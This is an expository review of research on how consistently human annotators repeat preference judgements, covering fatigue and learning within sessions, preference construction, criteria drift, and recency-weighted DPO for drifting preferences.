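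Some studies check consistency without repeating any comparisons. For *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared AI-written texts that argued against a claim. Each evaluator saw 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts per claim, and 83–89% of their choices fitted the ranking implied by those same choices. Each text appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average, so a ranking could fit most of the choices even if the evaluator had guessed. The paper therefore compares the fit with a random baseline, and the evaluators did significantly better than this baseline in 34 of 45 tests. This shows that many choices were not random, but it does not show how often people would repeat them.

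Language researchers more often have annotators repeat labels on single texts. In the two-week test by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement ranged from 69% for judging sentiment to 81% for deciding whether a phrase refers to something. Every annotator scored between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the overall rate of 74%. Clearer categories may raise self-agreement. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice and scored about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

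The interval between the two judgements matters too. Abercrombie and colleagues' review found two earlier studies that varied it. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators repeat a task matching words with their translations, and consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from a week to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that people changed more of their ratings as the interval grew from minutes to days. The annotators may have forgotten their first answers or changed their minds. Of the reviewed papers that made their interval clear, most repeated items within a single session, when annotators were more likely to remember their first answers.

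Tests with longer intervals show that some parts of a judgement are more stable than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Shvets measured agreement between the rounds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as decision-model stability. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels.

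The expert had invented the categories, so misunderstanding them can't explain the low agreement on labels. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same labels in much the same order but started them one step earlier or later. Line-by-line agreement can therefore be low even when someone has repeated most of their interpretation. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a supposedly human annotation came from an AI model, but one person's results are not enough evidence for such a test.

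Comparisons may be easier to repeat than ratings. For *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people judged twice how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed, and their rankings were more reproducible than their exact scores. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one annotator who rated the same AI-generated images six months apart. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54 on a version of kappa that penalises large changes more heavily, and most of the changes were to the next score up or down. Such small changes would reverse a preference only between images that the annotator considered about equally good.

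Language models usually repeat their labels more reliably than people do. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the news task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than the human annotators in *From Citations to Contributions*. As that paper points out, a model can be consistent by repeating the same bias every time. Replacing people with a model would therefore make the labels more stable, but not necessarily a better guide to what people prefer.

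### What repeat agreement implies for accuracy

Researchers can use annotators' self-agreement to calculate the highest accuracy that even an ideal model could reach. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if they could judge an item attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers.

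Suppose someone chooses their favoured option with probability p each time, and their two answers are independent. The answers match if the person chooses the favoured option twice or the other option twice, so the repeat agreement r is:

r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution that is at least one half, gives:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The best possible model always predicts the favoured option, so it matches a single label with probability p, the chance that an annotator picks that option. If r, the rate at which annotators repeat their choice, is 0.68, as in the memory study, then p = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2 = 0.8, and the highest possible accuracy is 80%.

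A model can therefore predict people's answers more often than people repeat them. A repeat test compares two noisy answers, while an accuracy test compares one noisy answer with a prediction that may have no noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested a reward model only on strong preferences. The model predicted 72.8% of them, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated strong preferences, but it still had room to improve because the formula gives a limit of about 85% for those labels.

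When p varies between pairs, the formula gives an upper bound. To see why, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a choice the person always repeats. Then, averaging over all the pairs:

repeat agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

best accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

The average of d can't be greater than the square root of the average of d², and the two are equal only if d is the same for every pair. Suppose someone always repeats their choice on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64%. Their repeat agreement is 0.36 + 0.32, or 68%. The best possible accuracy is also 68%, because no model can predict the coin tosses. This is the worst case for a model, because d is never greater than 1, so the average of d is at least the average of d² and the best possible accuracy can't be lower than r. A repeat agreement of 68% therefore puts the best possible accuracy somewhere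 between 68% and 80%.

Grouping similar items narrows this range. Gordon and colleagues group items by how much annotators disagree about them, then calculate how often labels in each group depart from the primary label. For a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, the average rate was 12.2%, which would limit accuracy against single labels to about 88%. Applying the same idea to the memory study gives a limit of 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. The combined upper bound is 79%, just below the original 80%.

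Sampling error and ties make a bigger difference. The ends of the repeat rate's confidence interval, 57% and 78%, give upper bounds of 69% and 87%. The formula also assumes only two possible answers, which leaves out ties. If ties account for as many mismatches as suggested earlier, the repeat rate among the remaining answers is 82%, which gives an upper bound of about 90%.

Other projects base the limit on agreement between different people, as Lv and colleagues did for research reports. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers voted on each pair of AI-generated graphic designs. On average, 74.1% of the votes went to the majority side, and the paper treats this as a typical rater's accuracy against the other four. However, each rater's own vote helps form the majority, and five people voting at random would average 69%. The 74.1% may therefore greatly overstate how much the designers agreed.

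When annotators remember and repeat their first answers, the upper bound on model accuracy calculated from self-agreement is too high. Suppose an annotator chooses their favoured option in each pair 70% of the time, so two independent answers would match 58% of the time. If they remember and repeat their first answer on a quarter of the pairs, the observed agreement rises to 68.5%. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 80%, although no model could predict more than 70% of their first answers.

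A real change of mind has the opposite effect. If an annotator has a firm preference on every pair but changes it on 32% of them before the second session, their repeat agreement is 68%. A model could still, in principle, predict every answer they gave in the first session, so 80% would no longer be an upper bound on its accuracy. The same model, frozen and tested on the second session, would be only 68% accurate.

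These cases are hard to distinguish with only two rounds of answers. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective texts were, then rescored some of them. Each annotator's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's second scores (0.68) than with their own first scores. Both annotators may have moved towards the same new standard. But the researchers chose some of the rescored texts because the annotators' first scores were far apart, and such texts are especially likely to have had an unrepresentative first score. The second scores could therefore have agreed more closely even if neither annotator had changed their standard.

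## Fatigue, boredom and practice during a session

Most of the repeat tests above compare answers that people gave days or weeks apart, but answers can also change within one sitting. Someone who has judged fifty pairs may choose more carelessly, press the same button repeatedly, or look at only one feature of each option. They may also have improved with practice. Transport economists have tested for these effects since the early 1990s, because they use people's choices between hypothetical journeys to estimate what travellers will pay for a faster or more comfortable trip. The evidence from labelling for AI is newer and much scarcer.

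### The choice scale

Researchers can let the Bradley-Terry formula change over a session by adding a choice scale:

P(A over B at question t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k_t × (s_A − s_B)))

The scores s_A and s_B stay fixed, and k_t is the choice scale at question t. At a scale of zero, the person chooses at random, and as the scale rises they pick the higher-scoring option more reliably. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the scale is 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time. If tiredness cuts the scale to 0.7, they still choose A more often than B, but only 67% of the time. For a pair with a score difference of 3, the same cut lowers the figure from 95% to 89%.

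A change of this size is hard to detect by repeating questions. For the pair with a score difference of 1, the chance that two answers match falls only from 61% to 56%. To detect that drop reliably, a researcher would need about 1,500 repeated pairs from early in the session and another 1,500 from late in the session.

Neglecting a feature can reverse a preference or make it easier to predict, while a lower choice scale only moves each probability closer to 50%. Suppose an annotator judges chatbot answers by accuracy and friendliness, weighted equally. Answer A is 2 points more accurate and answer B is 1 point friendlier, so A leads by 1 and the annotator chooses it 73% of the time. If they stop checking accuracy, B leads by 1 and they choose A only 27% of the time. If they stop noticing friendliness instead, A leads by 2 and they choose it 88% of the time.

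Researchers can distinguish more random choices from neglect of a feature by fitting feature weights separately to early and late answers. More random choices lower the model's scale, which shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, whereas neglect shrinks only the neglected feature's weight. However, the model multiplies the scale by the weights, and researchers can estimate only the product from the data. They therefore cannot tell someone who came to care half as much about every feature from someone whose choices had become twice as random.

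A habit of pressing the left-hand button can also look like randomness. Suppose the habit is as strong as a score difference of 1, and the interface puts the options on random sides. An annotator whose preferred option scores 1 point higher will choose it 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right, or 69% overall. An analyst who ignored the sides would conclude that the scale had fallen from 1 to 0.8. If the sides are recorded, the analyst can include the habit in the model as a separate term.

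### A falling scale in a survey about trains

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from *Use of the logit scaling approach* (Bradley and Daly, 1994), which analysed a survey for the Dutch Railways. About 240 people chose between pairs of train services that differed in fare, journey time, number of changes and comfort. The interviewing software began with a pair in which one service was clearly better. It then showed pairs drawn from nine services, in random order, until it could work out the person's full ranking, which took 10 to 16 questions.

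Bradley and Daly fitted one set of feature weights to all the answers, with a separate choice scale for each position in the sequence. With the scale set to 1 at the second question, it was 0.74 at the fifth, 0.63 at the tenth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. If people gave the expected answer to a pair 73% of the time at the second question, they would give it 65% of the time at the tenth and 56% from the fifteenth. The separate estimates are imprecise, and the scale rose back to 0.59 at the fourteenth question, but the downward trend remained when Bradley and Daly grouped neighbouring questions.

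People's priorities seemed to stay the same. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders when the model kept the scale constant, and 11.56 or 11.24 when it let the scale change. Letting every feature weight vary with the position of the question did not significantly improve the fit. This suggests that people chose more randomly rather than ignoring features. However, there were only about 200 answers at each position, so the test could have missed a minority who did ignore features. Bradley and Daly advised researchers to ask for no more than about ten comparisons in one experiment.

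The software's choice of questions could also explain the falling scale. Nine services make 36 pairs, and a full ranking requires the order of every two services that are adjacent in the ranking. Showing pairs at random would take about 33 questions on average to cover all the adjacent pairs, so the software must have skipped pairs whose order it could already infer. *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (Bradley and Daly, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the software also left out any later pairs in which one service was clearly better.

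Services far apart in a person's ranking are the easiest to order from that person's other answers, so the pairs left until the end would tend to be services the person rates almost equally. A model that gives everyone the same weights can't account for all of these near-ties. The resulting hesitation would look like randomness and lower the estimated scale, even if nobody was tired. Bradley and Daly checked their method on simulated answers and found no fall in scale. But their simulated travellers all had the same preferences and answered the pairs already chosen for the real travellers, so the check could not have exposed this problem.

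### Nine samples without a consistent decline

Daly later re-examined the result with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012). They analysed five travel surveys, splitting some into separate samples. Each survey had a fixed set of 8 to 16 questions, shown to each person in a random order, so late questions were no harder than early ones. The table shows the choice scale at the last question for seven of the nine samples, from models that give everyone in a sample the same feature weights.

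| Sample | People | Questions | Scale at last question (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Other Danish travellers | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |

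The scale rose significantly in the second and third Atlanta samples and fell significantly only among the Danish travellers who were not commuters. Hess and colleagues found no steady decline in the other two samples, from Sydney and another Australian city, and found possible signs of learning in the latter. They reached the same conclusion about fatigue with models that let people differ in their feature weights.

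The Danish decline doesn't look like fatigue either. The scale dropped to 0.35 at the second question, then recovered to between 0.55 and 0.84. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to the first question, where people chose the left-hand option so often that journey time had no significant effect on their answers. This habit made the first answers easy to predict, so the later ones seem more random by comparison. A high choice scale therefore doesn't always indicate careful judgement.

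Hess and colleagues suggest that the Dutch survey gave such a different result because people got bored when the same nine services kept reappearing. The software also tended to leave close comparisons until last, which is at least as plausible an explanation, and both could have contributed.

Earlier studies, which Hess and colleagues review, reached different results. Adamowicz and colleagues (1998) found neither learning nor fatigue over eight questions, while Phillips and colleagues (2002) found more random answers in the second half of a set of twelve. Caussade and colleagues (2005) found that answers became more consistent over the first nine questions and less consistent after that. Brazell and Louviere (1996) reported a similar rise and fall in an experiment with 96 questions. Savage and Waldman (2008) found that answer quality declined among people who responded online but not among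 those who responded by post, which is worrying for labelling projects because most run online.

Hess and colleagues found that letting the scale vary made almost no difference to their estimates of what people would pay. Estimating separate feature weights for each question improved the fit in most samples. Most of the variation in weights had no clear direction, but in the rail survey people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety by different amounts, which a change in the scale alone can't explain.

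These results are reassuring about short surveys but much less informative about long labelling sessions. Sixteen questions is about a quarter of one session in the kidney experiments, and the travel options had two to six features, so they take far less effort to read than two long chatbot answers.

### Fatigue in some people and practice in others

The average scale can stay level while some people choose more consistently and others less so. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) say in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited* that this helps explain the mixed findings, because the estimated size of order effects depends on whether the model allows people to differ in both their preferences and how randomly they choose.

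In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate how many people change during a session. They asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland sixteen questions about protecting rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each question offered two conservation schemes, which cost money and saved different species, and the option of doing nothing. The researchers split the questions into the first eight, the next four and the last four, then used a model to estimate the share of people who followed each of several patterns, such as changing their feature weights only in the early questions.

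In Campbell and colleagues' study, about 66% of people seemed stable throughout. Roughly 17% changed how they weighed the features, and a similar share changed how randomly they chose. When the researchers assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, the choice scale was about 12% lower in the last four questions than in the middle four. A lower scale means more random choices, so this looks like fatigue. But once they allowed for different groups, the people whose randomness changed seemed to choose less randomly at the end than in the middle.

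The estimate that a third of people were unstable may be too high. In the group whose feature weights changed, people cared far more about cost in the first eight and last four questions than in the middle four. In the group whose randomness changed, choices were much more predictable at both ends than in the middle. Tiredness would not normally produce either pattern, but the model's design could. It gives everyone the same sensitivity to cost in the middle four questions, and it requires stable people to keep that sensitivity throughout. Someone who chose the cheapest scheme all sixteen times would fit the stable group badly, and would fit better in a group that cares strongly about cost in twelve questions. The model could therefore classify a person with firm, unusual preferences as unstable.

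For the same reason, a striking result is hard to interpret. Among people whose weights changed late in the survey, the number of fish species saved no longer had a clear effect on their choices, while cost had a very strong one. They may have been saving effort by comparing only costs, as some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions, or they may have been choosing by cost from the start.

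In *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020) studied more than 3,500 people in the Netherlands, who each made up to 18 choices between two meals, in random order. They assumed that a person could pass through three phases: answering at random while still learning, answering according to their preferences, and answering at random again because of fatigue. The timing could differ from person to person, and people could skip a phase but not go back.

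The first group of participants saw each meal's price, taste, cooking time and a simple health rating. About 17% of them began in the learning phase and stayed there for five questions on average. Only about 5% were in the fatigue phase by the last question, or 7% in a version of the model that let the risk of fatigue vary between questions. In the simpler version, the share answering at random fell from about 19% at the first question to about 6% at the last. If a reward model could predict 90% of attentive answers and half of random ones, its accuracy would rise from about 83% to 88% over the session, with no change in the reward model or in anyone's preferences.

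The information people received seemed to affect how many began by answering at random, though those who did may have been careless rather than inexperienced. In a second group, which saw calories, saturated fat and sodium instead of the health rating, along with an explanation of what counts as healthy, 22% began by answering at random. In a third group, which saw the same figures without an explanation, 27% did. If unfamiliarity causes some of this early randomness, labelling projects could reduce it by giving clearer guidance or discarding a few practice questions.

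Castelein and colleagues' model applies a single scale to all the features, so it can't detect a participant who stops looking at most of them. It would have to classify someone who began choosing only by price as attentive or random, though neither description fits.

Judgements also become less reliable within a single question when people rank many options. Bradley and Daly had about 300 bus commuters rank nine versions of a service, and treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The scale, which is lower when choices are noisier, was mostly 0.2 to 0.5 times as large for the fifth to eighth choices as for the first. Castelein and colleagues found the same tendency when 2,261 people ranked sixteen political goals. A developer who splits a long ranking into equally weighted pairs will therefore train partly on the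 least reliable judgements.

### Preferences between AI outputs

The travel, fish and meal surveys measured preferences between short lists of features. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary preference labelling. Their 94 participants each judged pairs of chatbot answers from 20 conversations, with one group reading the answers and the other listening to them. Participants scored every answer from 1 to 100 and said which one in each pair they preferred, with ties allowed.

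The average score did not change over the 20 trials, although people became faster. Based on the reported rates of improvement, listeners took about a quarter less time on the last trial than on the first, and readers took over two fifths less. Listeners could not speed up as much because they had to play each answer in full at least once. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the steady scores as a sign that people became more efficient and did not reduce their effort.

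Steady average scores are weak evidence of steady effort. If an annotator who would normally score two answers 80 and 60 carelessly swaps the scores, the average is still 70 but the preference has reversed. The researchers could have looked for such errors by checking whether people agreed less with other participants' preferences in later trials. The only attention check came at the start of the session, so it couldn't detect a later loss of concentration. The study therefore shows that people did not become more generous or harsher, but not whether their choices became more random.

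Broukhim and colleagues did find an order effect within pairs. People gave the second answer they saw or heard a score about 2.6 points higher than the first. This would change the preferred answer only in close cases, since the typical gap when people named a winner was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. The Danish travellers showed the opposite bias, tending to choose the left-hand option, so a developer can't correct for order by assuming people always favour the first option.

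Earlier questions can also influence later answers. Campbell and colleagues, citing Day and colleagues (2012), distinguish position dependence, when an answer depends on how far into the session a question comes, from precedent dependence, when it depends on what the person has just seen. For example, a mediocre chatbot answer might look good after a run of poor ones. Showing the pairs to each annotator in a different random order stops these effects from consistently helping any one answer, but they still affect each label.

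Some projects look for fatigue by timing their annotators. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. The annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the labels of one very fast annotator, partly because this person was a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. Leaving this person out changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

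Neither check is strong evidence of label quality. An annotator who skims every pair will also keep a steady pace, and a single annotator has little influence on the average of seven. If the other six preferred one system's stories 60% of the time, removing a seventh who tossed a coin for every pair would change the result by only 1.4 percentage points. The fast annotator may well have been reliable, but the researchers would have needed to repeat some pairs to show it.

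Time per question can also be misleading when answers are slow. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, unstable answers took longer, so a project that discarded the quickest answers as careless would keep many unstable ones.

### Tasks with a right answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure a decline in accuracy directly. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, people sorted small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine of these annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but were at least ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

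These nine cases show that passing an attention check does not guarantee steady work, but they can't tell us how common declines are, because Mou and colleagues picked these annotators for having declined. Some falls of this size would occur by chance. If an annotator labelled 100 images in each half with a constant 90% chance of labelling each correctly, their accuracy would fall by ten points or more about 1% of the time. A search through hundreds of steady annotators would therefore find several apparent declines. Comparing the number of annotators who got worse with the number who improved by the same amount would show whether accuracy generally tended to fall.

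Mou and colleagues also cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The radiologists may have made more random errors in the late morning, or they may have become more cautious and flagged more scans of every kind. Greater caution would also have led them to catch more cancers, so telling the two explanations apart would require the detection rate for cancers.

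Sentiment labelling, such as marking a text as positive or negative, falls between a matter of taste and a question with a right answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through a training batch and seven further batches, and measured how many times in a row they gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. The trend was clear for two of the annotators, and their runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between annotators was falling fastest. The paper interprets the longer runs as "autopilot", or labelling without thinking.

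It is reasonable to suspect fatigue when annotators repeat the same label in longer runs and agree less in later batches, but a change in the texts could have the same effect. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 60% of the texts and the other two 20% each, the average rises to about 1.8, even with careful annotators. Chance-corrected agreement also tends to be lower when one label dominates. To rule out a change in the texts, the researchers could shuffle each batch's labels and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. The batches also cover the whole project, so the trend may reflect boredom with the work over time more than tiredness within a sitting.

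In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and paid crowd workers judged whether social media profiles were real or fake. Both groups spent less time on each profile as they went on, and the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. Crowd workers can earn more by finishing quickly, so they have a reason to rush that the volunteers in many academic studies don't have. But some groups of testers were both faster and more accurate than others. Timings alone therefore don't show whether annotators who speed up are becoming skilled or careless, so a project needs to include some questions whose answers it can check.

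## Changes in what the annotator is choosing by

Tired annotators may choose more randomly even if their preferences stay the same. An annotator's priorities can also change, so that they give more weight to one feature of an option and less to another. Labels from before and after such a change will conflict on some pairs, however carefully the annotator answers.

### Which choices a change of weights reverses

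Suppose an annotator judges chatbot answers by accuracy and brevity. At first, each point of accuracy adds 1 to an answer's score and each point of brevity adds 0.5. Later the weights swap. The table shows the chance of choosing answer A under the Bradley-Terry model, and what that chance would be if the choice scale had halved instead.

| How A compares with B | Original weights | Weights swapped | Choice scale halved |
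|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more accurate, 1 point briefer | 82% | 82% | 68% |
| 3 points more accurate, 1 point less brief | 92% | 62% | 78% |
| 2 points more accurate, 2 points less brief | 73% | 27% | 62% |

Halving the scale doesn't reverse any preferences, and swapping the weights reverses only the preference in the third pair. When one answer is more accurate and the other is briefer, an annotator with the original weights chooses the more accurate one if its lead in accuracy is more than half the other's lead in brevity. After the swap, the annotator chooses it only if its lead in accuracy is more than twice the other's lead in brevity. Preferences reverse only for pairs between these two limits.

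If the differences in accuracy and brevity are independent and follow the same bell curve, about 20% of pairs fall between the limits. A model that had learned the original weights perfectly would pick the annotator's new favourite about 80% of the time. A researcher who repeated only pairs outside the limits would find no reversals.

### Preferences that form while people answer

Some people may have no settled weights when they start. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often build a preference when asked for one. In one experiment, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

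Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. Slovic explains that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money offered. When the prizes were things like restaurant dinners, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

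These reversals come from changing the type of question, so they don't show that preferences drift over time. But a labelling project that switches from ratings to comparisons halfway through could make preferences appear to change. Repetition alone may not remove the reversals. The experiments that finally eliminated them also used feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which few annotators face.

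Choosing can also change the weight a person gives each feature. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each feature before, during and after the decision. People came to like the features of the chosen job more and those of the rejected job less. In a follow-up, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) found that such shifts faded within minutes. Sharot and colleagues (2012), however, reported effects of choice that lasted for years. A brief shift could affect an annotator's next few labels without affecting the next day's.

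Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested whether preferences become more stable with practice in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They introduced 84 students to annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. One group read descriptions of the sounds, and another listened to them. A third chose between pairs with an obvious winner, and a fourth chose between pairs that required real trade-offs. Everyone then compared all 45 pairs of ten new sounds and rated each one.

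Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the person later rated the chosen sound below the alternative. In the group that had only listened at first, violations fell from 35% of choices at the start to 21% at the end. The fourth group showed no significant trend, and the researchers conclude that difficult choices had already helped its members settle their preferences. However, total violations did not differ significantly between groups in the planned comparisons.

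Confidence predicted stability poorly. Students were most confident in their later answers if they had started with easy choices, and least confident if they had started with hard ones. Training annotators on obvious pairs might therefore make them confident before they have worked out how to handle trade-offs.

In another of the experiments, 39 students chose twelve times from sets of three microwave ovens. Violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Both figures are high, since random choice would produce about 67%.

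The fall in violations doesn't prove that preferences settled. An annotator whose priorities changed at a constant rate would show the same fall, because their later choices were closer in time to the final ratings. To rule this out, researchers could repeat pairs after equal intervals early and late in the session and check whether the late repeats matched the original answers more often.

What people learn may also be specific to the choices they see. Amir and Levav (2008) studied choices that included a decoy, an option clearly worse than one alternative but not the other. They found that people could learn to pick the option that was clearly better than the decoy while remaining unsure how much each feature mattered to them. Other researchers have found that decoys can help people decide how much each feature matters, so the effect may depend on the task.

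Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish settling on how much weight to give an attribute from acquiring a taste for it. A new beer drinker who gradually learns how much they dislike bitterness is settling on a weight, and their early choices are noisy evidence of their later ones. If they come to like bitterness, they have acquired a taste, and their early choices are misleading about their later ones.

Most of these experiments used unfamiliar or artificial choices. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that many real-world preferences are stable and that laboratory work may exaggerate how often people construct preferences as they choose. An experienced programmer comparing two pieces of code probably has firmer preferences than a student comparing unpleasant noises. Judging a new kind of chatbot behaviour may be closer to the student's task.

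### Criteria that change as people see more outputs

Annotators may also revise what counts as a good answer because of the answers they see. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Nine people with coding experience graded a language model's attempts to pick out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after noticing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

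Two participants began by failing any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Suppose nine of the ten entities in one output are proper nouns, but only two of the ten in another. Both outputs fail the first rule, so a person comparing them must decide on other grounds. The second rule makes the choice easy because only the output with two proper nouns fails.

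One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, to match their earlier grades. High repeat agreement can therefore hide a change of criteria. A project could reduce this by telling annotators that they may revise their standards and letting them regrade earlier work, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme.

The researchers doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they are judging. Their study was too short to show this, since some participants stopped after ten grades and the longest grading spells lasted about ten minutes. One participant thought that everyone should see at least 20 examples before choosing criteria, which suggests that some of the drift was ordinary learning. But if a project keeps replacing its model, annotators will keep seeing new kinds of mistakes to consider.

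### A considered change of mind

People can also change their priorities for reasons they could explain. A participant in the kidney study might at first count a patient's drinking against them, then decide this is unfair. The participant's answers would change, and stay changed, on pairs where drinking had been decisive.

The kidney data can't show how often this happened, because choices do not reveal the reasons behind them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues note in an earlier paper, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), that people's values tend to be more stable than the way they apply them. For example, someone could consistently believe in treating patients equally and still be unsure whether that means ignoring their criminal records.

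People can also change their judgement of an answer after they experience its results. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that developers should collect people's judgements over time, because people may not foresee an answer's consequences when they first see it. Someone might prefer the more detailed of two travel plans until they try to follow it. Their later judgement rests on better information, so the change is not noise.

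### Giving recent labels more weight

A developer who expects preferences to change can give recent labels more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does this, non-stationary DPO, which modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference labels without first fitting a separate reward model.

Their first step is to let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time. The aim is to learn the scores at the present time, T. Since older labels may reflect different scores, the second step gives a label from time t the weight

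γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest time step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has a weight of about a half, and one from 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.08. The third step multiplies each label's usual loss by its weight and adds up the results:

loss = sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log P(chosen over rejected at time T)]

The last step comes from ordinary DPO, which calculates scores from the language model's own probabilities. The difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores is

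τ × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and τ controls how far training can move the model from that reference. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and recent labels have the most influence. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

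Suppose an annotator judges one pair at twelve time steps, choosing A the first eight times and B the last four. An unweighted Bradley-Terry fit favours A by log(8/4), or 0.69. With γ set to 0.8, the eight early labels have a combined weight of 1.70 and the four later ones 2.95, so the fit favours B by 0.55. Discounting the early labels is an improvement if the annotator changed their mind, but a mistake if they started pressing the same button without reading.

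Discounting also wastes information when preferences are stable. With γ at 0.95, a weighted average of 100 equal batches of labels is about as precise as an unweighted average of 39. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on a dataset with fixed preferences, but a loss might be noticeable in a project with fewer labels.

They also prove, for a simplified class of models, a limit on how much reward the method can lose. For a given amount of drift, this limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Comparable limits for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much. The proof sets γ using an upper bound on the total drift, which a developer would rarely know.

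### How well recency weighting worked

Son and colleagues tested recency weighting on simulated changes in preferences. In one test, they gradually changed the labels from the survey opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Recency weighting predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Telling the language model when each label was given, without weighting the labels, made little difference.

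In other tests, one automated scorer supplied the early labels and another the later ones. Recency weighting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary methods when the switch came late and reversed most labels. A majority vote would produce this gap, since the old labels still outnumbered the new ones. Son and colleagues report that the two approaches performed about equally well when the switch reversed 70% of labels or fewer.

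The changes in the kidney study were much smaller, so recency weighting would probably make little difference for a typical participant over eight days. It might help with someone who had changed a lot.

The method also had an advantage in the tests on one dataset, because the researchers calculated γ from the known time of the switch. With 100 time steps, their formula gives a γ of about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer with real labels would have to estimate when preferences changed, or choose γ by testing models on recent labels. In a simpler simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so a rough choice may sometimes be good enough.

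### Detecting a change and tolerating noise

A sliding window is a blunter way to favour recent labels, because it discards everything older than a fixed age. In Son and colleagues' simpler simulation, a window of 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, eventually did about as well as recency weighting. Larger windows included conflicting labels and were less accurate.

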